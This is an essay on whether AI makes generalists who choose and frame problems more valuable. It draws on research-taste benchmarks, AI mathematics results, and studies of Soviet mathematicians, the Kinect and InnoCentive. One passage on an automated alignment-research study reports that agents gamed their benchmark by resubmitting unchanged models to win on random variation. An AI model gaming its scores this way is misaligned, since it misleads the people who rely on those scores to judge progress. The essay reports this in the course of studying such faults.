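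People still make most of the decisions about what to do, at least in coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, which included what to do and what would count as finished, while Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do the work. Claude also made about 30 percent of the planning decisions, so a model in which the tool contributes only implementation is already too simple.

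In *Genius on Demand* (2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb consider AI that can create new knowledge. In their model, the most capable people move in the short run to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, AI may completely displace routine workers if it becomes nearly as efficient as the most capable people.

### Who decides within a team

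Agrawal and colleagues model a team of two people, one good at spotting opportunities and the other at knowing what to do with them. They ask which of the two should control the work in between, given that every conversation between them takes time or effort.

If the person who is good at judging payoffs is in charge, the person who finds opportunities has to report every one. Putting the finder in charge saves conversations when most attempts fail, because the two need to talk only when an attempt succeeds and somebody has to make use of the result. But it also weakens the finder's motivation, because every success requires a consultation, so the finder puts in less effort than the other person would.

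A better tool can affect who should be in charge in two opposing ways. It reduces differences in implementation skill, which favors giving control to whoever has better judgment. It may also make success more common, in which case the two arrangements need about the same amount of talking and small advantages decide which is better. In the one case the paper works out in full, the tool's quality doesn't affect who should be in charge, though the paper attributes this to its particular equations.

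They illustrate the idea with publishing, where desktop software shifted control from typesetters to editors, and later systems let individual writers handle the whole process. They also mention a shift in architecture from drafters to designers to "AI-assisted generalists", but offer no data for it.

### Whether broad people find more

That remark is one of the paper's few mentions of generalists. The only evidence the paper cites about them is a 2018 study by Teodoridis of what happened to researchers when Microsoft's Kinect sensor made machine vision easy to use. Nothing in the model links γ to breadth, and the paper even calls the team member who spots opportunities an "opportunity specialist".

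Generalists and specialists may each have an advantage in finding problems. A person who has worked in several industries may notice that a hospital is doing by hand what an airline automated years ago. A specialist may notice that a figure is slightly too high, as the number theorists did with their class groups. In the model, a better tool would make both people more valuable, but there is no reason to expect the generalist to have the higher γ.

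The Claude Code data suggest that knowing about the task helps. Anthropic had Claude rate how much each user seemed to know about their task. An accountant who had never programmed in Python but could state exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert. Among users rated as novices, 15 percent of sessions reached verified success, meaning that Claude judged them successful and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. For users rated intermediate or higher, the figure was between 28 and 33 percent, so most of the benefit came from getting past the novice stage.

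Whether the user was a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. This favors generalists with a working knowledge of several fields over those who know only a little about each. However, Anthropic did not measure breadth. It based its expertise ratings partly on how precisely people framed their instructions and what they asked Claude to check, so some of what it calls expertise is skill at framing.

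### When everyone can find opportunities, or they run out

In the basic model, a tool changes M but not γ. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a tool might also improve opportunity judgment, but they note only that people might then do more work in total. Such a tool would have a larger consequence for premise 2, because it could make finding opportunities more important while removing the advantage of people with a talent for it. With M at 20, the two designers produce 20 and 80. If an AI tool that suggests improvements raises both to γ = 0.8, each produces 80. Total output rises from 100 to 160, and the better finder's lead of 60 disappears.

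*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) makes a related argument in direct reply to the three economists. It accepts that judgment became the scarce complement when prediction became cheap, but argues that AI now produces competent-looking judgment at almost no cost. On this view, the scarce things are now verification, legitimacy and reliable knowledge of where work came from.

Opportunities may also become harder to find as a job goes on, which is an assumption in the paper's general model. Suppose each designer's chance of finding something halves after the first round. With M at 10, the better finder's expected output drops from 40 to about 13, and the other's from 10 to about 7. The better finder's advantage falls from four to one to about two to one, because skill at finding improvements is worth most when many remain to be made.

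Demand also limits the value of finding problems. The model describes a single worker for whom each improvement is worth a fixed amount. If everyone in a trade gets the same tool, customers may want only so much more of what the trade produces, and each improvement will then be worth less. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers this question by discussing a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans writes that this may be true for lawyers if lower prices and better service bring in more clients, but that otherwise there may be less work and fewer lawyers.

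He draws on a mechanism that Gans and Goldfarb (2026) call "focus" in *O-Ring Automation*. When a machine takes over some essential tasks, workers have more time for the rest and do them better, so the remaining bottlenecks can become more valuable. For example, a manager freed from scheduling can prepare properly for a difficult negotiation. This mechanism gives a second reason for premise 2, one that holds even if nobody finds more problems. It applies only if the work left to humans is a real bottleneck, and that bottleneck may not be framing.

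In software, AI coding tools seem to have raised the value of verification as well as, or perhaps more than, the value of deciding what to build. Demirer and colleagues estimate that after GitHub developers had adopted the full range of these tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, they made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of code changes). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. The researchers attribute the difference to work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes.

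Demand has been slower still. Demirer and colleagues tracked four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps became more common overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share found almost no audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data don't show which. If many of the new apps solve problems that hardly anyone has, the ability to choose a problem people care about is still scarce. But if people already have about as many apps as they want, even someone who chooses well will gain little from being able to build more.

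Even where demand holds up, the work that remains need not go to people with broad roles. Gans gives the example of a radiologist whose hospital starts using AI to read scans. The hospital could create a broad job that combines advising other doctors with overseeing the AI, or it could split the work between a senior clinician who only advises and a second specialist who only monitors the AI.

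## Whether AI can choose and frame problems itself

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assumed in their model that a machine never spots more opportunities than a person does. Premise 3 similarly requires that, outside the model, people rather than AI continue to select and frame problems. People might keep this role because they are better at it, which researchers can test. They might also keep it because the goals are theirs to set, in which case even a machine that framed problems better than anyone would be working on somebody's behalf. Whose goals count is a question of authority that researchers can't settle by testing.

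### Whether AI and experts prefer the same research

Safety researchers, who try to prevent AI from causing harm, have a practical reason to ask whether AI can choose research projects. If AI speeds up work on making models more capable, safety research may need AI's help to keep pace. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same safety proposals as experienced researchers do.

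The study began with 93 proposals that people had presented in an Anthropic fellowship program. A Claude model worked backward from each proposal to questions that might have prompted it. One question was what research would help when defenses score well in tests but new kinds of attack still get through in use. The model then wrote 135 new proposals from a final set of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

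Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. On these 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers make the same choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice 60 percent of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

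One pattern in the models' mistakes concerns framing. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60 percent implies that it did far worse than chance on the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models tended to pick the proposal that answered the question better, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' agreement with the researchers on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the models seem to have taken the question as given and judged how well the proposals answered it, while the researchers judged whether the work was worth doing.

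Agreement with experts is a good measure of whether a model could stand in for a colleague who comments on proposals, but a poor measure of whether the model or the experts are right. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model with better judgment than the ten researchers would have lost marks for disagreeing with them. The researchers also had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, which is little time to judge a project that could take months.

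*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) used 80 pairs of possible next steps based on 19 machine-learning papers. It counted a model's steady disagreement with a paper's authors as a difference in preference, not an error. The models repeatedly leaned toward scaling up or generalizing a result. Whether that is bad taste or just different taste depends on what the research is for.

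Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 23 percent, they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would keep working in new situations. In 21 percent, they gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility. Because judgments depended so much on what each person expected to happen, Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies stick to researchers' narrower areas of expertise. If narrower expertise would produce better judgments, that counts against premise 4, that generalists frame problems better than specialists.

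### Choosing an approach once people have set the goal

AI does far better when somebody has already defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Each fault already had benchmarks, standard tests that produce a score. Five agents at a time read the literature, proposed ways to retrain the model, tried them, compared scores on a shared leaderboard and started again, for up to 48 hours.

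For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in the field and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, the agents closed 82 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

The comparison favored the agents, which could learn from every result, while each person submitted an idea once and could not improve it. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Anthropic, which supported the study, therefore treats the result as evidence for a way of working in which AI finds promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison.

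Another part of the study is more relevant to premise 3. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so human direction didn't noticeably help the agents on these problems. But people had already decided that sycophancy was a fault, what counted as sycophancy and how to score it. When a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) similarly argues that even if AI takes over every task with a score attached, people still have to decide which scores are worth raising, and why.

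People also have to watch how the agents raise their scores. In 39 of 1,601 attempts the agents cheated, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model so that random variation might give it a better score. This raises the score without serving the purpose people chose it for.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 models and 24 human experts could plan experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. To remove coding skill from the comparison, a separate AI agent wrote the code, while each model decided what to try and interpreted the results. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Skill by this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Sherburn's definition of research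 taste includes picking interesting problems, but the test fixes the problem in advance.

In a test closer to daily research, Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* says Claude "matched" the human's judgment at those same rates, which would be a much weaker result. But it also says the test was whether Claude could pick a *better* next step, which fits gentic.news's account.

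Anthropic seems to go further still in estimating that Claude led 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and humans supervised the work. An agent that takes a project from plan to result can be said to lead it even if a manager assigned it, so the figure doesn't measure how often Claude decided what was worth researching. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises that outside evaluators will monitor metrics like this one, which should make the figure easier to interpret.

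### Choosing the question

AI tends to do worse when a test leaves the question open. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI's research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A model could fall short of that standard and still choose better questions than most researchers do.

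*IdeaTaste* (2026) seems to find the opposite. Six models read the research literature in four areas as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with the papers researchers published in those areas in 2026. Together, the proposals covered the tasks and methods that researchers went on to work on, but they rarely included the specific approaches the researchers took. The study concludes that AI has less trouble finding a direction than turning it into a workable plan.

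I suspect most of the conflict comes from what each study measured.

Ninety thousand proposals can cover most of a field's directions even if none of them is for the best one. Hall and Myers instead asked whether AI's questions were better than an expert's. The proposals in *IdeaTaste* were also only written plans, whereas the agents that worked on sycophancy and deception found good approaches by trying about 150 and learning from the scores.

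*IdeaTaste* also provides evidence on whether AI notices what others miss. Experts reviewed AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which, and rated the AI proposals furthest behind on chance of success. AI ideas that no human paper shared received the lowest ratings. Reviewers may undervalue unfamiliar ideas, but this suggests that when the models departed from what humans were pursuing, they mostly found weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

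### Who posed the problems that AI solved in 2026

AI has gone further in solving problems in mathematics than in any other field. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The list ranks problems by how often papers mention them, so a problem reaches it only after many mathematicians have agreed on what it is and that it matters. The count is therefore almost no evidence of whether AI can choose or frame problems itself.

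With the Exponential Time Hypothesis, computer scientists posed the question, and AI found both the approach and the answer. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which you get a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" and must decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles grows exponentially with the number of letters. OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation on October 26, 2026, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

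People had a larger part in two other results. The number theorist Carlo Pagano guided Google DeepMind's agents in proving their case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude models inside Anthropic, settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

| Result | Who posed the problem | Who chose the approach | Who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
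| Exponential Time Hypothesis (Anthropic's refutation) | Computer scientists | AI | AI |
| One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Cohen and Lenstra, in the 1980s | AI agents, guided by a number theorist | AI agents |
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, in 1859 | A mathematician working with AI | A mathematician working with AI |
| OpenAI's 372 results of October 6 | Mathematicians and computer scientists | Mostly a single AI agent | AI |

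The last row comes from the largest release of the autumn. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, with full solutions to 63 percent of those and special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI says that almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot check how much direction the other prompts contained.

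This release gives some reason to doubt that cheaper solving makes choosing problems more valuable. Mathematicians normally choose problems very carefully because a bad choice can waste years. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result very roughly at between $100 and $1,000. At that price, OpenAI could try thousands of problems and keep the few hundred results that worked, without needing to predict which problems it could solve. Choosing problems carefully remains valuable when each attempt is expensive, as when a company tests a drug on patients, or when nobody can cheaply check whether an attempt has succeeded.

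Even trying every problem requires a list of problems. As Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes, AI's greatest successes in mathematics up to August came from problems posed by Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a writer who worries that people are using up good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" and that such problems could become scarce. If that happens, the ability to pose new ones will be more valuable. The people who have posed them so far, like Cohen and Lenstra, mostly knew the field in depth.

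None of these results shows AI posing an important question itself. The closest case from 2026 is Claude's search for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on the search and that the prompts included "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit." People chose the field and set the standard for findings, though Claude seems to have had some freedom over where to look. The word "again" suggests that Claude had been settling for easy findings and that someone had already objected.

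AI has, however, shown the kind of breadth that Epstein credits to generalists. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favorite trick is to replace a geometric shape with an object from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that the trick and two papers built on it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart." A model trained on most of mathematics can apply ideas across more fields than any person could study, so generalists may lose this advantage before specialists lose theirs.

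### Whose goals they are

Even if AI comes to pick better questions than any researcher, the hospital whose patients leave before seeing a doctor would still have to choose between shortening everyone's wait and making sure that seriously ill patients stay. An AI system could predict whom each aim would help and what it would cost, but it could not show which one the hospital ought to prefer, because that depends on how much the people responsible care about each group. Similarly, the safety researchers who weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently would still have to decide whose weights to use, even if a more capable model could identify which techniques will work.

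Mathematicians had a version of this argument in October. After OpenAI's release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics said in a statement, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that people widely mocked the sentence, and he compares it to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those strange identities. Nobody owns an open question in mathematics, so a field has little standing to forbid others to answer it, whereas a hospital has a much stronger claim to decide what its own emergency department is for.

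Aaronson wants human understanding to stay at the center of mathematics. He expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 papers could do all sorts of new things with them, unless people are happy to let AI do the understanding and applying as well. Ownership of goals has the same limit, because it gives people the right to keep framing problems, but they can give up that right whenever doing the work themselves seems too much trouble.

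Setting a goal is also much less work than framing a problem. In Simon's example, a family tells an architect that it wants a house and gives a budget, and the architect works out nearly everything else. If AI replaces the architect, the family still decides what it wants, but nobody is paid to frame the problem.

For now, letting AI choose and frame problems is risky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. People who can state their aims precisely have an advantage with such a model. But Mowshowitz also says he had thought models were past this problem, which suggests a flaw in particular models that developers can fix.

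The argument from ownership doesn't favor generalists. People get the right to set a goal by owning the company, holding the office or being the patient, not by having broad experience. A hospital director answers for the emergency department whether she trained as a surgeon or an accountant. She might hire a generalist to help her decide what the department should aim for, but the generalist would have no more right to set the goal than AI does, and would keep the job only by doing it better than AI.

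## Whether broad knowledge helps scientists and inventors

To earn a living by framing problems, generalists would also have to do it better than specialists, which is premise 4. Science is a good place to test this because databases record the subject, authors and later citations of millions of papers. Researchers can use them to measure how broad a scientist's work is and how often it is cited. But citations are a poor measure of framing, because a paper may be cited for asking a good question, for answering an ordinary question well, or because its author is famous.

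### Why scientists specialize

The economist Benjamin Jones gave the best-known explanation in a 2009 paper on the "burden of knowledge" and the "death of the Renaissance man". Each generation of researchers has more to learn than the last before it can add anything new. Researchers can study for longer, or master a smaller area and work with people who know the neighboring ones. Risha, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Replacing the Renaissance Man*, compare such teamwork to a blacksmith, a mason and a carpenter combining to form a Leonardo da Vinci, and ask whether these teams are more than the sum of their parts.

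If Jones is right that people specialize mainly because learning takes so long, an AI tool that can explain any field should let them cover more fields. But AI is also producing new knowledge, which adds to what they have to learn.

So far, specialization has been associated with more citations. Gaétan de Rassenfosse and his colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, studied about 30,000 biomedical researchers who had each published at least 100 articles over 30 years. Specialists' articles received 25 percent more citations than generalists', according to the ETH Board's *The days of the generalist are gone. Long live the specialist!* That figure is the gain associated with one standard deviation of extra specialization, based on comparing the same researchers at different points in their careers. Early in a career, the gain was 75 percent.

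De Rassenfosse attributes the result to visibility. Researchers belong to an "invisible college" of people who follow one another's work, and those who stick to one topic become better known in it. If he is right, specialists may collect more citations for work that is no better. The sample also leaves out anyone who never reached 100 articles. De Rassenfosse warns that people who specialize too narrowly can pursue dead ends or master technology that becomes obsolete. Many of them probably dropped out before reaching 100 articles.

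### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Whether breadth or depth helps researchers more may depend on how fast their field is changing. This is hard to test because successful researchers make their fields change faster. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) avoided this problem by studying a change that came from outside the field, when the Soviet Union's collapse revealed decades of hidden mathematics.

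The Soviet Union had some of the best mathematicians in the world, but the state restricted their travel and stopped them from publishing abroad or working with foreigners. They were further ahead in some subfields than in others, partly because of which subfields influential teachers had worked in early in the century. When the system collapsed around 1989, mathematicians elsewhere had many new results to absorb in subfields such as integral equations and Fourier analysis. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told The New York Times in 1990 about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, and then learned from a Soviet mathematician that people in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

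Teodoridis and colleagues used a database that assigns each paper to a subfield, 33 of which make up theoretical mathematics. They left out Soviet authors and anyone who had published fewer than four papers in the 1980s. They then scored the variety of each person's papers from that decade:

diversification = 1 − √(sum of the squared shares of papers in each subfield)

The researchers counted mathematicians who had published in only one subfield, and so scored 0, as specialists. They counted those with scores in the top 10 percent, above 0.290, as generalists, and dropped everyone in between. This left 6,358 mathematicians, about two-thirds of them specialists.

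A mathematician who divides her papers evenly between two subfields scores 1 − √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.293, barely enough to count as a generalist. The broadest person in the sample scored 0.531, equivalent to an even split among four or five subfields. Epstein or Shipper would probably call everyone in the sample a specialist, since they were all professional mathematicians, so the study compares narrow specialists with slightly broader ones.

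The researchers compared each group's output before and after the collapse, in the subfields the Soviet results affected most ("faster fields") and in the rest ("slower fields"). They also weighted papers by citations, counting a paper with 10 later citations as 11 papers.

| Change in output after the collapse | Papers | Papers weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists relative to generalists, slower fields | −8% | −22% |
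| Specialists relative to generalists, faster fields | +26% | +43% |
| Generalists in faster fields relative to generalists in slower fields | −23% | −37% |
| Specialists in faster fields relative to specialists in slower fields | +5% | +16% |

The second row combines two published estimates. Weighted by citations, specialists' output fell 22 percent relative to generalists' in slower fields. The change was 83 percent more favorable to specialists in faster fields, which implies a relative gain of about 43 percent there (0.78 × 1.83 ≈ 1.43). INSEAD Knowledge's *Creating, Fast and Slow*, a summary by one of the researchers, overstates the gap by reporting that specialists published 83 percent more papers than generalists. The 5 percent in the last row is too small to distinguish from chance.

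Generalists did better in slower fields and specialists in faster ones. Teodoridis and colleagues argue that specialists in a slow field gradually use up its promising combinations of ideas, while generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere. When a field speeds up, plenty of new ideas emerge within it, and specialists absorb them sooner than generalists do.

Generalists in faster fields lost ground even though the Soviet results were available to them too. Competition for collaborators may be part of the reason. The number of collaborators fell 31 percent for generalists in faster fields and rose 18 percent for specialists in those fields, each relative to their counterparts in slower fields.

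The same pattern appeared in Japan, where there is no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians. This suggests that the result wasn't simply due to Soviet emigrants competing for jobs, which might have hurt generalists more. The pattern also held when the researchers compared specialists and generalists with similar publication records before the collapse.

The study measures output, so it can't distinguish choosing a good problem from solving it quickly. Specialists in faster fields also gained in papers ranked in the top 5 percent by citations. The researchers suggest that these specialists used the new knowledge to fill more fundamental gaps in their field. That would be good problem selection, but fast work on already well-known problems would produce the same numbers.

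### If AI speeds up every field

OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results in October 2026 resembles the Soviet windfall because in both cases a large body of finished work arrived at once from outside the usual community. If AI does the same in one field after another, the study suggests that specialists will gain at generalists' expense. Generalists might do even worse than they did in the 1990s. A mathematician with one fast subfield and one slow one had to keep up with a surge of new results only in the fast one, but if every field speeds up, she will have to keep up with a surge in each field she works in.

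The study can't settle this, because it compares faster fields with slower ones and there may soon be no slow ones left. In that case, generalists would have more to keep up with, but also more new ideas to carry between fields. Teodoridis and colleagues also caution that their result may not apply to a scientific revolution that overturns a field's foundations, as Einstein's physics did. Specialists' habits may then be of little use, as the bridge experts found when researchers changed the rules of their game. The Soviet results gave mathematicians more to know without changing how they worked, whereas AI may change both.

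AI might also make it much easier for generalists to keep up. A mathematician in 1990 had to read unfamiliar Soviet papers herself or find somebody who had, while a mathematician today can ask a language model to explain them. Hayati, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research*, found that researchers working across disciplines use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge while keeping control of the search for new ideas. But the researchers had the most trouble verifying AI's output when they most needed its help. A biologist who asks for help with statistics because she knows little about it would have trouble noticing a mistake in the answer.

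*The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, describes a similar danger. A geoscientist can now produce professional-looking cloud software from a few simple prompts without knowing enough computer science to evaluate it. Funders want to see something tangible, so researchers may be tempted to do without the computer scientist. The letter says shared AI tools can still help disciplines work together if the relevant specialists help frame the problem and validate the solution. This counts against premise 5 (that generalists need little depth of their own) unless the generalists have specialists to call on.

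After a computer confirms that a theorem is true, a generalist may still not know whether the theorem is surprising or which question it makes worth asking next. A person would need to know both to frame problems in that field.

### How a game controller changed research teams

The closest precedent for the claim about AI and generalists is Microsoft's Kinect, a video-game accessory released in 2010 that let people play games by moving their bodies. Before then, researchers who wanted a computer to follow movement in three dimensions usually had to write complicated software to interpret camera images. Even the best cameras for the job, which cost $10,000 to $20,000, left researchers with much of the programming to do. The Kinect did most of this work automatically and cost $150.

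*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) describes how Microsoft's Kinect got into laboratories. When it went on sale on November 4, 2010, a maker of electronics kits offered a prize, soon raised to $2,000, for software that would connect it to other devices. Microsoft threatened to work with law enforcement. A week later Héctor Martín, a Spanish student, won the prize. Because neither Microsoft nor the research community had planned for this, economists can treat the Kinect's arrival in research as an accident and compare research before and after it.

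Florenta Teodoridis, who also co-wrote the study of Soviet mathematics, examined how the Kinect, a cheap motion-sensing technology, affected research teams in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018). It replaced some of the motion-sensing specialists that teams would otherwise have needed, and made it easier for specialists from other areas to take part by collaborating with generalists. Suppose a doctor who studies sleep wants to measure how much patients move at night. Before the Kinect, she would have needed an expert in motion sensing, but afterward an engineer who knew a little about both medicine and sensors might have been enough.

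This matches much of the argument about AI. A machine took over a difficult technical skill, teams needed fewer people who had it, and generalists became more useful as connectors. But the depth still came from specialists, though different ones than before. A team's makeup also doesn't show who thought of the project. In the example, the doctor was a specialist, and she framed the problem before she met the engineer.

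Furman and Teodoridis studied individual researchers instead of teams. They used papers from nearly 200 journals and more than 1,800 sets of conference proceedings in computer science and electrical engineering, covering the four years before and four years after the Kinect's launch. They compared people who worked on motion sensing with others who had similar earlier records, including output, breadth and numbers of co-authors.

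Researchers new to motion sensing gained most. They published more, on more varied topics, and moved further from their earlier work. One who had studied sound waves went on to detect seizures in infants by combining sound with video. Researchers who already worked on motion sensing also gained, though less. Within this group, those who had focused most on motion sensing gained most, so automating their main technique did not make them obsolete. One researcher in this group adapted his or her methods to diagnosing malaria and identifying tumors.

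The result for newcomers needs some caution, because the study defines them as people who started publishing on motion sensing after the Kinect appeared. Researchers who take up a new tool may be unusually ambitious, and matching them on past output may not fully correct for that. The Kinect's low price may also explain part of their gain, as Furman and Teodoridis acknowledge. The result for established specialists depends on academics' freedom to choose much of their work, which lets them use the time they save for something else. Many workers lack that freedom. A company programmer hired only to write motion-tracking software might have lost the job.

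This study comes closer to measuring problem selection than citation counts do, because it tracks which topics people chose. One researcher told Furman and Teodoridis that the field had been moving from how to capture shape and motion to how to use that information. Premise 2 predicts this kind of shift when technical work becomes easier. However, changing topics doesn't show that the new topic was a good choice, and the specialists changed topics too.

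Nagle and Teodoridis (2020), in *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, used the Kinect to study breadth directly, comparing researchers of similar ability whose past work varied in diversity. They present breadth as a way for skilled researchers to recognize new knowledge from outside their fields and integrate it into their work. Recognizing that a games accessory could be useful in a laboratory is much like opportunity judgment, so the study is some of the most direct support for premise 4 in research on scientists. But noticing a use for a new tool is only a first step toward deciding exactly what problem to solve with it.

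The Kinect replaced one technical skill and left people to make the connections between fields. Language models, however, could hurt generalists because they can explain archaeology to an engineer and engineering to an archaeologist, at least roughly. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, argue that language models reduce the cost of "generalist cognition", much as steam power reduced the cost of mechanical work. They expect close substitutes for this cognition, such as routine writing, to lose value, while specialized tools, good data and oversight become more important. If connecting fields mostly means explaining one field to people in another, AI may substitute for that work too. Generalists would keep an advantage where the work depends on knowing which people to bring together and persuading them to cooperate.

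### Outsiders who solve other people's problems

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to determine longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the prize's board, insisted that the answer had to come from astronomy. John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock. His success is weak evidence that people without narrow training have an advantage, because he was an outsider only to astronomy. He knew a great deal about clocks, and Parliament had already defined the problem and how accurate a solution had to be.

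*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studies InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solving scientific problems. It examines 166 problems from 26 companies, most of which had already tried to solve them in their own laboratories. The site advertised the problems to as many as 80,000 scientists, and the companies accepted solutions to 49 of the problems. The average prize was about $30,000.

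The researchers measured knowledge distance, or how far a task lies from what a person already knows, by asking people who had submitted solutions to rate the problem from 1 (inside their own field) to 7 (outside it). Each additional point raised the estimated chance of winning by 3.3 percent.

The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. Only 320 people completed the survey, and 39 of them were winners. When Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded people who had worked in teams, the effect of distance was no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to the smaller sample. The companies' own scientists had presumably tried their field's standard methods before posting a problem. Outsiders therefore had an advantage on the remaining problems, but they might have done much worse on problems the insiders had already solved.

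The successful outsiders were not usually generalists either. Once the analysis accounted for distance and gender, people who listed fewer scientific interests were somewhat more likely to win. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007) gives an example from the same data. Leading toxicologists inside and outside a company could not work out whether an odd result in a drug study was a sign of toxicity. A scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography, which studies the structure of proteins, solved the problem within weeks using methods common in her field. Like Harrison, she had deep knowledge that the people working on the problem lacked.

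Problems were more likely to be solved when they attracted solvers whose interests differed more from one another, and also when each solver had fewer interests on average. In one case, an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist all submitted winning solutions to the same problem. A company may therefore gain more from showing a problem to many different specialists than from hiring one person who knows a little about each of their fields.

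AI could take over some of this work. Nearly three-quarters of the prize winners had adapted a solution that they or someone else had already developed. With a model trained on the methods of both toxicology and crystallography, researchers can try one field's methods on the other's problems without a prize or a website.

Scientists at the companies, not the solvers, chose the problems and decided what would count as success. They set this out in statements two or three pages long, with help from InnoCentive's staff. A solver could still reframe a problem in a narrower sense by representing it differently. Jeppesen and Lakhani compare this to describing a circle, which is easy if you use its radius and harder if you use horizontal and vertical coordinates. The crystallographer must have seen something in the toxicology result that made it look like a problem from her own field. That is part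 of framing, and she could do it because she knew another specialty in depth.

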